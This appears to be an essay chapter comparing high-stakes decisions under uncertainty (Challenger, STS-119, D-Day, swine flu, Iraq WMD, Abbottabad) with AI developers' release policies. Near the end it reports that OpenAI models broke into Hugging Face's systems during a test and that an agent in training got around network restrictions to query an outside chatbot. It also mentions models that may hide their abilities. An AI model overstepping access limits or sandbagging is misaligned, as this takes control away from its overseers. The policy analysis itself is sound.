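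Waiting helped because engineers knew which questions they still had to answer. They had dismissed a technique that finds cracks with electric currents because the probe was too large for the valves. After the second review, they developed a version that could screen the valves without polishing them. Tests also indicated that a crack too small to detect would need several flights to grow into a break. The third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew safely on 15 March, about a month later than first planned.

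By then the engineers could quantify some of the risk. Bergin's *PRCB boosts FRR opportunity to approve March launch for STS-119* (2009) gives their estimate of the chance that a broken valve would cause the tank to vent hydrogen: 1 in 4,500, with a 90 per cent range from 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 1,400. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about 29, but the imprecision mattered little because even the highest figure would have added less than a twentieth to the historical risk of losing a shuttle, which was 1 in 62 (two losses in 124 flights).

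That estimate covered only one way the valve could cause harm. In a test, a quarter-gram fragment pierced the pipe wall when it struck a bend edge-on at about 580 miles per hour. Because a puncture was possible, the case for flying relied on the screening to make a loose fragment unlikely, and on simulations in which few fragments hit hard enough to cause a leak. Engineers had designed a reinforcing plate that stopped the fragment from escaping, but they disagreed about whether it needed more tests before it was used, and the programme concluded that Discovery could fly without it.

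Kohut and Cohen wrote their account for NASA's magazine and present the case as proof that the review process worked. Independent reporting confirms the main events, including the managers' preference for launching. But the case does not show that the delay prevented an accident, since nobody knows what the valves would have done in February. NASA could also delay without much disruption, because it had until about 14 March before a Russian flight to the space station would have pushed the launch into April. It is harder to know whether the objectors would have prevailed on the last possible day.

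### The weather forecast for D-Day

Allied commanders planned to land troops in Normandy between 5 and 7 June 1944, when the moon and tides would be suitable. The National WWII Museum's *Pressure, The D-Day Weather Forecast Story* lists the weather limits they set in advance, including winds of up to 10 knots on the coast and 18 at sea, no more than 30 per cent cloud cover below 8,000 feet, and visibility of over three miles. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, needed a forecast about 36 to 48 hours ahead.

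The US Army Air Forces, Britain's Met Office and the Royal Navy each provided forecasts for D-Day. They had the same observations but used different methods. Irving Krick, the lead American forecaster, looked for past weather maps that resembled the current ones. The Met Office says that this worked well in continental climates but was harder to apply to British weather. Hogben (1994), who was one of the navy's two forecasters, recalls in *Forecasting D-Day* that Krick trusted his own five-day forecasts completely, while the senior British forecaster doubted any forecast more than about a day ahead.

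American forecasters expected high pressure to turn aside an approaching storm and leave clear skies on 5 June, while the British expected the storm to arrive. James Stagg, the chief meteorologist, had to combine these views into one briefing for Eisenhower. In the early hours of 4 June he sided with the British and recommended a delay, and Eisenhower postponed the D-Day landings by 24 hours. The storm came, as *The Weather Forecast That Saved D-Day* recounts.

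That evening Stagg predicted a short break in the weather. Eisenhower provisionally decided to land on 6 June and confirmed the order early the next morning. The weather on the day was good enough but far from perfect, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *How a weather forecast made history*, and many paratroops came down far from their targets.

The different consequences of waiting help to explain why Eisenhower was cautious about the first date and bold about the second. On the morning of 4 June, he could postpone by a day and still have another chance within the same period of suitable tides. By the evening, many ships had already been to sea and would soon have had to refuel. Another postponement would probably have meant waiting about two weeks for the tides, with no moonlight for the paratroops and more time for the Germans to discover the plan. A forecast could therefore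 justify going ahead in the evening even if it would not have done so in the morning.

On 19 June, one of the next possible dates, a severe storm hit the Channel and wrecked one of the Allies' artificial harbours. On 4 June Eisenhower could not have known this would happen, so the storm is not a reason to think he decided well, although it made his choice look even better.

Because Stagg gave a single briefing, the commanders did not have to choose between rival theories of the weather, but their decision depended heavily on his judgement. Smithsonian's *One Weather Forecast Changed the Course of WWII* reports that Eisenhower had often stopped at Stagg's office in the preceding weeks to ask about the day's weather, and had come to trust him. A board that hears from its chief forecaster only when an AI model is due for release has no such chance to compare forecasts with results.

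The outcome of D-Day did not settle which group had forecast best. According to Scientific American's *How the success of D-Day hinged on a weather forecast*, Krick claimed after the war that the Americans had made the successful forecast, while Stagg credited the team led by the Norwegian Sverre Petterssen. Hogben thought that no forecaster had been consistently right or wrong. Some evidence suggests that German meteorologists saw the same break in the weather, but that their commanders either ignored it or did not expect an attack, and were away from their posts.

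### Judging a decision by its outcome

If Dalal and colleagues' figure of 13 per cent is about right, a launch like Challenger's would have gone safely about seven times in eight. The managers' reasoning would have been just as poor, but no commission would have investigated it, and the managers would have taken the flight as further evidence that cold did not matter. Conversely, delaying STS-119 was reasonable because nobody had enough evidence in February to know that a launch was safe. The risk that engineers later calculated implies that it would almost certainly have succeeded.

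Good decisions can also end in disaster. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 launches after careful reviews, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster, and 10 after careless reviews, each with a 13 per cent chance. It should expect 1 disaster after a careful review and 1.3 after a careless one. Someone who studied only the disasters would find that over 40 per cent had followed good decisions, even though a launch was 130 times as likely to end in disaster after a careless review.

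Choosing cases by their outcome can also make ordinary features of a decision look like warning signs. Managers overruled engineers before Challenger, but Griffin also overruled objections before STS-121, which returned safely. Bergin describes dissent as a regular and welcome part of shuttle meetings. Researchers would need to count all the launches that went ahead despite objections, including the forgotten ones, to find out how much an overruled objection raises the risk.

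Hindsight affects even a careful reanalysis. Dalal and colleagues used only data from before the accident, but they knew which part had failed and that temperature was the variable to examine. In January 1986 the O-rings were one of many known problems with the shuttle. But on the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had singled out both the part and the cold, so the managers have less of an excuse than they would if the warning had come only after the accident.

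Records made before the outcome is known give a fairer basis for judging a decision. Thiokol's charts still show what its engineers advised before the Challenger launch. Before the Normandy landings, Eisenhower wrote a short note to release if they failed, saying that he had based his decision on the best information available and that any blame was his alone.

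## Case histories from public health and intelligence

Before D-Day, forecasters disagreed about the weather, and Stagg gave Eisenhower a single briefing that he could use. Three later American presidents received less useful advice. In 1976 Gerald Ford's advisers told him that the probability of a flu pandemic was unknown. In 2002 US intelligence agencies told George W. Bush's government they had high confidence that Iraq possessed banned weapons. In 2011 Barack Obama heard estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan, and they ranged from about 40 to 95 per cent.

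### Swine flu and the missing probability

In January 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Most of the sick recruits had the ordinary strain, but a few had a swine flu related to the virus of 1918, which had killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus, so it was clearly passing between people. But by March investigators had found no such spread anywhere else in the world.

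*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what happened next from files and interviews. On 10 March a committee of experts met to advise the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, and one eminent virologist thought a pandemic very likely. They gave these estimates to the two researchers afterwards but did not compare them at the meeting, where they agreed only that a pandemic was possible and that the country should prepare for it.

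David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability, the answer was "Unknown". Mathews later explained that an unknown probability had to be more than zero, and that this was enough to act on. The same day, he wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and was projected to kill a million Americans. Most of the experts put the risk at 20 per cent or less, but within five days Mathews was presenting it as certain.

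Mathews had also merged the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Few committee members expected it to be that deadly. Someone who gave the virus a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and a 2 per cent chance of being that deadly if it did spread, would put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500.

On 24 March Ford met a group of leading scientists and asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead. Every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to wait in his office for anyone who had doubts to share privately. One of the scientists later regretted not telling him that the government should hold off vaccinating until it was sure of the threat. Others had assumed the decision was already made. Russell Alexander, the committee member who had argued for caution, was not invited. If each scientist had written down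 a probability before the meeting, Ford would likely have learned of differences of opinion that he could not see from a show of hands.

In July, after months without a new case, Ford asked whether anything had changed. His senior health official replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg write, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown.'" A numerical estimate that fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would have given Ford a reason to reconsider.

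Phrases such as "strong possibility" can hide disagreement about how likely something is. Collins retells the best-known example in *Words of estimative probability*. In 1951 Sherman Kent's office at the CIA reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent took this to mean about 65 per cent, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. They had all approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed. Members of a release committee could likewise agree that a model poses a "serious risk of misuse" while having different probabilities in mind.

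Many of the flu experts thought it unprofessional to put a number on a judgement not based on laboratory evidence, and feared that the public would misunderstand it. Those concerns are a reason to explain what the number is based on. Some of the experts did give probabilities when asked that year for a colleague's academic paper. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the main benefit of giving numbers is that two people whose numbers differ have to work out why.

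### Making the vaccine and giving it

In his memo, Sencer called the situation "go or no go" and allowed about two weeks for the decision. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and would soon slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise them. But this deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Nobody could receive it for months, so the government could have ordered it in March and decided later whether to use it.

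Alexander had asked the committee at what point officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. CDC staff had already rejected a stockpile because the vaccine took two weeks to protect people, and they feared that air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Their argument was serious, though some sceptics in state health departments said afterwards that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer could have set an automatic trigger for moving from the stockpile to mass vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a stated size.

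Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians received the vaccine in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came. In November doctors began to report vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed. By January officials had estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, though the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, with a 1 in 2 million risk of death. Among 40 million people, those risks amount to roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths.

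The suspension also blocked vaccination of elderly and sick people against a different flu strain, Victoria, which broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January. Their Victoria vaccine existed only in doses that also contained the swine flu vaccine, so officials could not release one without the other. In February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the combined doses for people at high risk, after a public meeting with a broader group of advisers.

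Sencer and a colleague who helped to run the programme later defended it. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. If the virus had spread, they point out, the protection would have far outweighed the small risk of paralysis. They had reputations to protect, but a rough calculation partly supports them. Suppose that vaccinating in advance costs 20 lives through side effects, and that in a pandemic it saves D more lives than a stockpile would. If p is the probability of a pandemic, vaccinating in advance saves more lives on average when

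p × D > 20

At a probability of 2 per cent, the lowest of the usual private estimates, D has to be more than 1,000, which is plausible for a pandemic that could have killed tens of thousands of people. If the probability had fallen to 0.1 per cent by October, D would have to be more than 20,000, which is much less plausible. So the plan to vaccinate everyone was defensible in March, but less so in the autumn, when officials carried it out without a new estimate.

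Nobody could have done this calculation in March, because the link with Guillain-Barré syndrome emerged only after millions of people had been vaccinated. This strengthens the case for separating the steps, since a government can store a vaccine without using it but cannot undo an injection. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to begin vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak is open to serious question. An AI developer can similarly finish a model, build its safeguards and recruit testers without promising a public release date.

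Setting a condition for stopping also requires knowing the background rate, meaning how often the event happens anyway. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after vaccination at the same clinic, and the county and nine states suspended their programmes. The CDC explained only afterwards that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. The deaths turned out to be a coincidence, and vaccinations soon resumed. If officials had published the expected number of deaths beforehand, states could have checked whether three was unusual. A developer that plans to withdraw a model after a certain number of cyberattacks would likewise need to know how many would happen without the model.

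### High confidence about Iraq

US intelligence agencies' joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (October 2002), expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and only moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme since 1991.

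A presidential commission's *Case Study* (2005) of the failure blames the agencies mainly for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It does not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. Other countries' intelligence services had made the same mistake. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgements, so protecting analysts from pressure would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

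The estimate acknowledged "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile but stated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents and possibly 500. The commission found that these figures came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts and from its capacity to produce such agents, not from direct evidence of a stockpile. A reader could not tell whether "high confidence" meant a probability of 80 per cent or 99 per cent, or whether it described the quality of the evidence. The secret estimate began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), made the claim more bluntly by dropping "We judge that".

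The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in writing from the nuclear judgement. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The bureau accepted the view of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and thought Iraq more likely wanted them for artillery rockets. It cited the large number of tubes, how Iraq had tested them and the lack of secrecy about buying them. The post-war investigators also concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

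This dissent was useful because it gave reasons that other people could check. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. But the US Army's rocket specialists, whose opinion had reassured the CIA, told the commission they had not known the specifications of those rockets. A company reviewing a release could ask anyone who objects to name the evidence they doubt and a check that might settle the matter, then have that check done before deciding.

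Recording the bureau's dissent did not change the majority's conclusion, and the bureau did not dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Some of its doubts were also easy to miss. It called the claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but in an annex many pages after the main text reported them.

### One source that looked like several

Almost all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories was made up by one man, an Iraqi code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the United States, but would not give American officers direct access to him. The Defense Department's intelligence service, which distributed his reports, did not try to check his reliability and left that to the analysts who read them.

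Three other sources, who each provided one report, seemed to confirm his story. American officials had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody had withdrawn his report, so analysts used it again in the October estimate. Another took back his claims a year later. The commission also found that a stream of short reports to the president made claims seem confirmed even when all the reports came from one source.

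Several reports from one source add little assurance, because they all share that source's errors. A developer would overrate its evidence if it treated a benchmark, an expert panel and a safety case as independent when all three relied on one weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities.

Analysts' confidence about biological weapons also made them more confident about chemical weapons. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons team had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a programme. The team moved away from that view because of Curveball's reports about biological weapons, reasoning that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The commission called this "layering", which means building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Someone who read both judgements would not have known that both relied on Curveball.

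Satellite pictures also misled the analysts. The agencies more than doubled their coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002. Analysts who did not know how much coverage had increased saw more activity in the pictures and concluded that Iraq had become more active. Similarly, an AI company that doubles its testing may find twice as many alarming answers from a model that has not changed. It should report how many tests it ran as well as how many produced alarming answers.

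The commission also criticised analysts for requiring proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. American policy required Iraq to provide that proof, but the commission thought the estimate should have been more neutral. Similarly, when a company makes a precautionary designation, its evaluators should still report how likely they think the danger is.

Analysts had also stopped treating contrary evidence as a reason for doubt. Pictures of one site showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had built a temporary wall to deceive them. If a clear road and a blocked road both support the same theory, neither is evidence for it. Evaluators who suspect that a model is hiding its abilities can make the same mistake, because they can explain away every failed task as deliberate. To avoid this, they could write down before the test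 which results would make them less suspicious.

### The house in Abbottabad

In 2011, analysts thought they had found bin Laden after following a man they believed to be his former courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team that had searched for bin Laden put the chance that he lived there at 95 per cent, and most of the others were near 80. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60 per cent because taking part in the debate about Iraq's weapons had made him cautious. A red team, a group told to challenge the evidence, gave the lowest figure, which accounts put at 30 or 40 per cent.

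Obama complained that these numbers confused him instead of making him more certain, and described the odds as about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that his advisers should have combined the estimates for him. The simple average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent is 69 per cent. They would also have given less weight to the red team's estimate of 40 per cent, because the team's instructions biased it downwards. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 per cent. In an interview with WUSF (2014), Friedman said that Obama's 50/50 had implicitly given the most weight to the least credible estimates.

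Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks this misreads President Obama. On Kay's account, Obama meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and that precise-looking percentages hid this ignorance. He was not calculating odds. A private remark about a coin toss is consistent with both readings.

The difference between 50 and 69 per cent would have mattered only if Obama's threshold for ordering the raid lay between them. He ordered it while describing the odds as even, so a higher estimate would presumably have led to the same choice. The pooling formula also mattered little, since the median of the four estimates is 70 per cent and the geometric mean of odds gives 75.

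American forces found and killed bin Laden on 2 May. An event with a 40 per cent chance happens quite often, so his presence does not show that the team leader's 95 per cent was the best estimate. The case is better evidence that asking for numbers reveals disagreement, which officials in 1976 never saw. It also suggests that somebody who understands the evidence should explain the disagreement before the numbers reach the decision-maker. According to Morell, everyone had seen the same intelligence, and their estimates differed because of their past experience. If so, sharing the evidence again would not have brought the estimates much closer.

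### Likelihood and confidence

Obama's advisers used the same percentages to express both how likely it was that bin Laden was there and how solid the evidence was. Intelligence agencies call the second of these confidence, and Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define it. In their earlier article, they propose defining it by responsiveness, which is how far the estimate might move if analysts had more time to gather information.

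They illustrate the idea with three imaginary reports. Each puts the chance that bin Laden is in the house at 70 per cent, but the reports differ in what analysts might believe a month later. The last column adds an assumed threshold of 40 per cent, below which the president would call off the raid.

| Report | Possible estimates after a month | Chance of calling off the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Little left to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0% |
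| Small changes likely | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20% chance), 0% (5% chance) | 5% |
| Decisive evidence possible | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50% chance), 0% (15% chance) | 15% |

With the first report, the president gains nothing by waiting, however thin the evidence is. With the third, waiting could prevent a pointless raid, but it gives bin Laden another month to notice the surveillance. The word "moderate" could describe the evidence in all three reports, so it would not help the president choose between them.

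The possible estimates in each row average 70 per cent, which is a useful check because analysts who expect their estimate to rise next month should already have raised it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range means the same as its midpoint if no part of it is more plausible than another. This amounts to Elga's disputed view that a rational person always has a single probability. Using the midpoint also works badly for small risks. They point out that if "remote" means anything from 0 to 10 per cent, its midpoint is 5 per cent, which would grossly exaggerate many dangers.

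Responsiveness is useful whichever side is right, because a company deciding whether to wait for another test needs to know if the result could change its decision.

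## The written rules of AI developers for release decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published rules for deciding whether to release a model. All three leave the final decision to people inside the company, and none states the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. They differ more in how strong the case for release must be and in what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

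| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (2025–2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff experts, with comments from colleagues | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, using early-warning tests |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A corporate governance body |
| Standard of evidence | A reasoned case that the benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An adequate safety case |
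| If a threshold can't be ruled out | Must state its view; has added safeguards in the past | Has treated the threshold as crossed | An alert comes before the threshold and starts a response plan |
| What the public sees | Risk reports, system cards | System cards | Model cards, some framework reports |

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centers on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it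 means for development and release.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, receive the report and the internal comments after the decision, with one exception. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must then also publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and how the comparison affected its decision.

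At least 200 Anthropic employees see the report without redactions, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. These measures help an employee who thinks the company broke its rules more than one who thinks it followed them but misjudged the risk. NASA's engineers could appeal that second kind of disagreement up to the administrator before a launch, but Anthropic's policy has no appeal that would delay a release.

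The reports are also not timed to releases. Each one covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in a report for about seven months. To cover such models, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Employees may therefore use such a model for weeks before outsiders learn of the risk.

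Anthropic must arrange an external review of a risk report if the trust asks for one. It must also do so if the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The trust has to approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A critical review could therefore appear 37 days after the board receives the report, and the board receives it after the chief executive's decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, came out in November and covered the August report. Anthropic says it is working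 towards having reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a rule in advance. The threshold is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together amount to a ninefold increase in scale in a normal year. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

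In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that, to cross the threshold, the new rate of progress must be double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose that progress would have slowed to a threefold increase a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. A ninefold increase equals two threefold increases in a row, so AI has doubled the rate, but the threshold is not crossed because the industry is moving no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that the slowdown and the help from AI may keep cancelling out. Even if they do, a company in this position would already owe half of its progress to AI.

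Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May. It publishes every change and described the April one as a clarification prompted by readers. Still, a threshold restrains a company less if the company can redefine it as its models approach it. Changes require the board's approval but only consultation with the trust.

The rule counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Counting forecasts gives the company time to prepare. But an external review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one or a particular model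 has crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether a crossing based on future models triggers a review.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached certain capabilities. The second version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a smaller set of plans that it expects to carry out on its own, the Risk Reports, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry that it says it can't commit to following unilaterally.

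Anthropic (2026) gave imprecise evidence as one of its reasons. The company had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Laboratory trials didn't resolve it, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished.

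Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model with six times the tested model's effective computing power could become dangerous. In 2024 the company acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It replaced the fixed figure with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By February 2026 it was reporting that such cases needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

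The other reason was competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later models may also be impossible for a single company to implement. It cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

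Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but worried that without a fixed point at which development has to stop, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. NASA's experience with foam and O-rings supports this concern. People who report on risk every few months can judge each small increase acceptable, especially if they compare the new risk with the previous one.

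Ambiguous test results are the weaker of Anthropic's two reasons to stop promising to pause. They are a better reason to gather more evidence, or to add safeguards whenever a threshold can't be ruled out. Anthropic added safeguards on this basis under its old rules, at what it called reasonable cost. The argument from competition is more relevant to the promise, but it depends on what rivals would do, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

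As the earlier example with a rival showed, a competitor's equivalent model reduces the harm and the benefit of a release together, which leaves the decision threshold unchanged. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on an additional benefit, the value of keeping a safety-minded company at the frontier. That value may be real, but Anthropic is badly placed to estimate it impartially. Requiring the board and the trust to approve such cases is a sensible precaution, although neither is fully independent of the company.

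### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

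Anthropic's promise to pause requires clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone. If it thought there was a 70 per cent chance of this, the promise would not apply, because that is hardly clear evidence. Doubt about competitors therefore releases the company from its commitment, and companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models. A precautionary designation works the other way, because doubt about a model leads to more protection. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so.

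The Decoder reports that a clause in OpenAI's rules lets it loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. When it announced the clause in April 2025, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain the more protective ones.

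OpenAI can loosen its rules only after a rival has released its model, so it can't act on a forecast. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it would do so while losing customers to the rival.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal to require all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before taking models past a series of agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't yet specify the limit for this check or how to pass it.

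### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and legal framework

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It requires them during development for a model with Critical capability, because such a model could open new routes to severe harm.

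Outsiders have questioned how well this structure works in practice. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit parent is exercising less oversight than it agreed to when the company restructured, though the group notes that much of the relevant information isn't public.

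In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and Europe. It covers risks such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. The framework calls for safety margins but gives no figure for them or for the acceptable level.

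OpenAI's framework deals with imprecise test results more explicitly than Anthropic's policy does. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. It also uses some tests to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though a high score on those tests doesn't prove that it has. These two positions are consistent only if the tests leave a wide enough margin. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out a threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. The framework presents this as an example of past caution and doesn't commit OpenAI to doing the same every time.

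For each model it approves, OpenAI writes down why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is useful for any uncertain decision, because staff then know what to watch for after release. For instance, if OpenAI released a model because novices can't do the laboratory work, it should reconsider the decision if novices succeed in a new trial. For its most capable models, OpenAI checks every six months whether the assessment needs updating. It may skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month.

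### Reviews before release

These rules mostly concern release to the public. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and said it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

It also set a default for unclear evidence. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. Unlike most release rules, this one has a deadline and specifies what to do if the answer is still unknown. The default proved hard to follow in September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Staff began looking into it within about 20 minutes,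 but the task ran for roughly another two and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that goal an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for it, so safety cases should not yet be treated as a settled condition of release.

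日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the safety reviews OpenAI set out in November, which take place between research, use by employees and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. The model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor before employees use it in their ordinary work. It can then access the internet and the company's messages and source code.

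Before public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, but the account does not indicate that it always does.

OpenAI has also let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors can look at a model before OpenAI decides whether to release it, but OpenAI has not given them a vote on releases. Anthropic's timetable for external review doesn't guarantee that outside reviewers see a model before the decision.

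### Google DeepMind and four other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) sets two thresholds, while the other companies mostly set one. The higher one, the critical capability level, is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce that risk. The lower one, the alert threshold, is a test result indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. An alert leads to a response plan, which can include pausing release or further development.

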